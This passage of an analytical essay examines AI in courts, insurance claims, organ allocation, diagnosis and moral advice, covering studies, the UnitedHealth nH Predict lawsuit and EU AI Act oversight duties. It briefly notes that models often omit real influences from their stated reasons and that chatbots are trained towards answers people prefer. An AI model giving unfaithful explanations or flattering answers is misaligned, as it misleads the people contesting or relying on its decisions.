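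A system that identifies the relevant facts and weighs them sensibly will get more results right, although a spreadsheet may do as well for a simple entitlement. Competence helps people contest a decision only if the system gives the reasons that actually produced the decision, and models often leave influences out of their explanations. Even accurate reasons are of little use to the person affected unless a tribunal can hear her reply and reverse the decision, and making the machine more capable does not provide one. Competence helps least with answering for the outcome, since even a flawless system would have no money to compensate her and no job to lose. People might one day treat machines as answerable, as Behdadi and Munthe's approach would allow, but they would have to change their institutions to do so.

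Some decisions have to meet more of these demands than others. A library that fines borrowers automatically needs only correct results and a desk where people can complain, but a court that sends someone to prison has to meet all three demands.

### Courts

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Each participant decides a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The case has four versions, which differ in how sympathetically the case papers portray the defendant and whether the lower court's decision is consistent with precedent.

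Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist judge. It followed precedent, and the defendant's character did not affect its decisions. Law students had behaved in much the same way, but judges were influenced by sympathy and followed precedent less closely. Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it to consider sympathy, but it still dismissed sympathy as legally irrelevant.

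Whether that is a fault depends on who decided better, the judges or the students. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary drafted by Claude at their request and then edited by them, Posner and Saran suggest that experienced judges are generally better at the job, and that GPT-4o's likeness to students is therefore a limitation. They credit judges with knowing when strict adherence to precedent would produce injustice. Some judges do, including those who refused the poisoner his grandfather's estate. But the experiment doesn't measure this ability, because a likeable defendant does not make a precedent unjust. If a counselling assistant went easier on charming clients, we would call that a failure of robustness. A better test would vary whether following the precedent would be unjust, much as *Blind Refusal* varied whether a rule deserved obedience. The experiment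 also had only thirty-one judges across four versions, or about eight for each.

Posner described another experiment in an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Participants had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. Formalism looks like an advantage for questions of this kind.

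Sentencing leaves more to judgement. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. They were also closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, and the paper infers from this that the models are closer to any plausible correct sentence.

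That inference fails because a model can be closer to the judges' average than the judges typically are and still be further from the right sentence. If five judges give 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years, their average is 8. A model that always gives 9 is 1 year from that average, while the judges are 2.4 years from it on average. But if the right sentence is 5 years, the model is wrong by 4 years and the judges are wrong by 3.4 on average. A model that stays close to the judges' average will also share any error they have in common. The study does support the narrower but still valuable conclusion that two similar offenders would be more likely to receive similar sentences.

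Consistent decisions don't necessarily give defendants reasons that they can contest. Posner said it isn't clear whether the arguments a model produces motivate its decisions. He also thinks that judges' published opinions often differ from how they really decide, so a model trained on those opinions learns what he calls the official story. If he is right, defendants do not always get the real reasons from human judges either. Human judges do, however, work within a structure of appeals and public criticism, and Posner wants to keep that structure even in cases so close that either result would be acceptable. He would rather have a person than a language model make the arbitrary choice, because people could then dispute the result.

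Courts that use models therefore mostly keep a person in charge. One US appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and disclosed that he had. Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026) examine a more ambitious arrangement, which they call "simulated judgments", in *AI-Judicial Simulation*. A language model helps write the opinion, and the judge keeps ultimate control over the reasoning and responsibility for the result.

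Private arbitration has gone further. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties agree to settle on documents alone. The system summarises each side's claims, and the parties check that the summaries are accurate. It then analyses the dispute and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises where necessary and signs. The parties' check is worth copying elsewhere because it lets them correct a missed fact before it affects the result. The arbitrator who signs the award is accountable for it. It is harder to tell how far she has judged the case herself, since an arbitrator who starts from a polished draft may look for mistakes in it without asking what she would have decided.

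### An insurer and a length of stay

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to his family's lawsuit, as reported in Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, his insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for a short period of rehabilitation and then judged him safe to go home, although a physical therapist's notes recorded that his muscles were still paralysed and weak. His family paid roughly $150,000 for him to stay in the nursing facility for about another year, until his death.

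The family and other patients are suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program that its subsidiary naviHealth built. The program compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how much care the patient will need. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement and threatened to dismiss employees who departed from them. According to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025), UnitedHealthcare says that only medical directors make coverage decisions and that the tool helps staff and families plan care.

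No court has yet decided who is right. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. A judge must treat the plaintiffs' allegations as true at that stage, so the order does not establish that they are. He let two contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth's policy documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about care. If nH Predict made those decisions instead, UnitedHealth broke its promise, even if the program forecast every patient's recovery perfectly.

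The lawsuit's best-known figure is the plaintiffs' claim that more than 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed, which commentators often misread as a 90 per cent error rate. But they also say in the complaint that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, as HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* points out. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The insurer could therefore have been wrong anywhere from 18 times, if every unappealed denial was sound, to 9,998 times, if none was. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate may well be below 90 per cent, but the figure doesn't show how far below.

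*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), gives better figures for a related decision, whether to approve admission to a skilled nursing facility. It covers requests that 19 insurers handled in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 per cent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of those, so about 17 of every 100 denials were reversed (0.18 × 0.95 ≈ 0.17). naviHealth processed half of the requests and denied 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent where insurers processed requests themselves. According to the American Hospital Association, insurers reversed 97 per cent of naviHealth's denials that patients appealed. Some reversals may reflect new documents rather than an initial mistake. The figures also do not measure the accuracy of nH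 Predict's forecasts, because they cover admissions rather than lengths of stay.

Medicare patients can appeal a denial through four levels of review. The plaintiffs say that whenever a patient won, UnitedHealth promptly issued another denial, and that it paid the few claims that came near the final level, so that no case ever reached a court. They also say that the company told staff not to show the program's reports to patients and doctors who asked for them. If this is true, patients had a formal right to appeal, but they could not see the reasons for a denial or count on a successful appeal to last.

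The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians, and who sat on the internal board that oversaw it. UnitedHealth may withhold the program's data, rules and source code. The plaintiffs can therefore learn much more about who was in charge than about why the program gave a particular patient a particular number of days. UnitedHealth has told the court that it began using nH Predict in July 2019, so the parties now mainly dispute what it used the program for. The court has not yet certified the case as a class action. Under the latest schedule, set out in the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to request certification, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

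The case is not evidence about the competence of language models. The Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports a statement by Optum, another UnitedHealth company, that naviHealth is not generative AI. If anything, the case shows what a less capable tool misses. A program that matches patients by diagnosis, age and living situation cannot take account of a therapist's note about weak muscles, whereas a language model could at least read the note.

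### Livers and diagnoses

Organ allocation forces a choice between patients who will all die without help. The British scheme for allocating livers that began in 2018 scored each patient by the survival that a transplant was predicted to add over the next five years. Put simply, with forecasts treated as certain, the score was

(years alive with the transplant, up to 5) − (years alive without it, up to 5).

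A 25-year-old who would live 3 years without a transplant and 40 with one scores 5 − 3 = 2. A 60-year-old who would live 1½ years without a transplant and 8 with one scores 5 − 1½ = 3½. He gets the liver, although he gains 6½ years and she would have gained 37.

One can defend the five-year limit because doctors can predict outcomes over five years far better than over forty, and because the older patient will die sooner without help. One can also think it unfair to the young. A competent language model could usefully point out the limit's effect to the committee that sets it, or explain to the younger woman why she is still waiting. But knowing what the limit does doesn't give the model the standing to choose it, and reasonable people disagree about how much youth should count. The younger woman's power to contest the decision is also incomplete if she can challenge only the inputs. She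 could correct a wrong blood test through her doctor, but the result also depends on the formula, so somebody has to be willing to hear complaints about that too.

In diagnosis, a randomised trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2024 suggests that pairing a doctor with a model does not automatically combine their strengths. Fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases, half of them with GPT-4 and half with conventional resources only. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had access to the model evidently did not take full advantage of it. The trial doesn't show that a model would beat a doctor at a bedside, because much of the relevant information had already been picked out in the written cases.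 It does show that having a doctor review a model's output doesn't guarantee a good result.

### Why trust in a model's moral advice is weak evidence

A doctor who asks a model about a patient's ethical claim to treatment may find the reply impressive. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) had Americans rate advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The raters considered GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

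The study measured perceived expertise, so it does not establish that people should defer to GPT-4o. A reader who needs moral advice is not always in a good position to judge it. We also have reason to expect high ratings whatever the quality of the reasoning, because developers train chatbots to produce answers that people prefer. Asking people which answer they prefer therefore comes close to measuring the success of the training, and high ratings are weaker evidence than usual of good reasoning.

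We defer to weather forecasters because we can check their forecasts against the weather. We can't check moral advice in the same way, but we can partly test an adviser by seeing whether it treats like cases alike and changes its verdict when a relevant fact changes. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice still shifted people's judgements, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence. The study used an early version of ChatGPT, but it also exposed a weakness in how people respond to such advice. A hospital ethics committee would do better to ask a model which considerations the committee has overlooked than to ask for a verdict, because members can check each consideration themselves.

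### Who answers, and who has time to check

If a learning system does harm that nobody could have foreseen, it seems unfair to blame its programmers or users, and pointless to blame the system. Andreas Matthias called this the *responsibility gap* in 2004, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Sarma calls the gap a mirage. She argues that an optimising system can bear no responsibility, so all of it falls on the people who design, deploy and operate the system.

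But those who worry about the gap already agree that the machine is not responsible, which is part of the reason the gap exists. Sarma would need to show that some person always deserves the blame, and an operator who could not have predicted the harm may not. Separating blame from liability is more promising. An employer pays for damage done by a careless employee, even if the employer was not careless. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The airline had to answer for the outcome without anyone having to settle who was to blame. When someone dies, relatives may want someone to be blamed as well as money, and liability rules will not always assign blame.

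In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Christopher Schmitz and Joanna Bryson (2025) worry that responsibility can be lost when an office uses a system whose moral status people dispute. They call these arrangements "ethics sinks" and argue that AI does not make them inevitable, because they result from how people design the technology and the institution around it. They want public bodies to keep clear human lines of accountability, ensure that staff can verify that the systems they work with function correctly, and introduce AI only where it does not undermine the body's legitimacy or its stewardship of what the public has entrusted to it. They think AI introduced on these terms could even make a bureaucracy more transparent. The woman who lost her benefit could then find out which official was in charge of the decision, and that official could not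 reply that the computer had made it.

Sarma's own advice is stricter. She wants people to check whether every consequential output meets the standards of the field, not just whether its format is right, and not to give the system the kind of authority that professionals give each other. She also wants interfaces to present outputs as statistical matches instead of speaking as "I", and organisations to keep the junior jobs in which people learn the judgement needed to check outputs.

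Most of this is sensible even if her argument about optimisation fails. The ban on authority is the least persuasive part, because we rightly defer to instruments that have proved reliable. A nurse, for example, trusts a thermometer without working out the patient's temperature another way. But she needs to know when thermometers go wrong, and nobody yet knows in comparable detail when language models go wrong in weighing duties.

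Sarma's warning about reviewers is the strongest part of the paper. An official who works seven hours on 35 files has 12 minutes for each. If a model drafts the decisions and the official's manager therefore assigns 210 files, each gets two minutes. Sarma predicts that the official will stop judging, start checking whether each draft has the expected features, and lose the ability to judge through disuse. The insurance cases contain similar allegations. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, naviHealth's internal documents set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the program's projection, which is about five hours for a projected stay of 20 days. Plaintiffs suing another insurer, Cigna, allege that a system let doctors deny claims in batches at a rate of about one a second. If those allegations are true, the doctors' involvement did little for patients.

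A better model does not solve this problem and may make it worse. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, whose 2010 review Sarma cites, found that people monitor automation less closely as it becomes more reliable. The official with 210 files meets about ten errors a day if one draft in 20 is wrong, which keeps her alert. If one in 2,000 is wrong, she meets an error roughly every two working weeks and is likely to miss it. Airports address a similar problem by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray images that security staff check. An agency could plant faulty drafts in the same way and publish how many its reviewers caught. It could also have reviewers decide a random sample of cases before they see the draft.

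When a system makes millions of decisions, people will review only a small share of them. Lazar's case for competent systems is strongest here. If a person reviews a decision only after someone complains, and many people never complain, then the system's grasp of the rule's purpose is the only protection when it applies the rule. Sarma would answer that such a system should not be making the decisions. This is defensible for prison sentences but hardly for spam filters, and benefit claims fall somewhere between.

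Hadfield, who defines competence by sensitivity to social sanctions, puts more weight on the surrounding institutions. She wants bodies that classify conduct as acceptable or not, quickly enough and in a form that machines can use. If a benefits system met a case its rules were not written for, such as a claimant who missed an interview because she was giving birth, it could refer the case to such a body for an authoritative answer. If the body published its answers, claimants could contest them and other systems could apply them to similar cases. But the body might become another overloaded reviewer unless the systems could identify which cases were new.

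### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies many of the systems in this section as high-risk. Its list includes systems that decide eligibility for public benefits, set prices for life and health insurance, triage emergency patients, or help courts or arbitrators apply the law. The list does not specifically include systems that private insurers use to refuse claims, but it would include systems that make comparable decisions on behalf of a public authority.

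Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a person to make each decision or sets a minimum time for reviewing each file.

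These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed above, but amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for those uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act also gives people significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which would give the woman who lost her benefit something to contest.

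American rules are narrower and vary by field. In September 2026 California banned firings decided by AI alone. The ban brings a manager into the decision, but workers gain little if the manager has no time to look into the names on the list he approves. The Medicare rules that Medscape described as new in 2023 also specify the basis for a decision. When an insurer decides whether care is medically necessary, it may not rely on an algorithm in place of the individual patient's circumstances, and a professional must review any denial on medical grounds. For Gene Lokken, those circumstances would have included his therapist's notes about his muscles.
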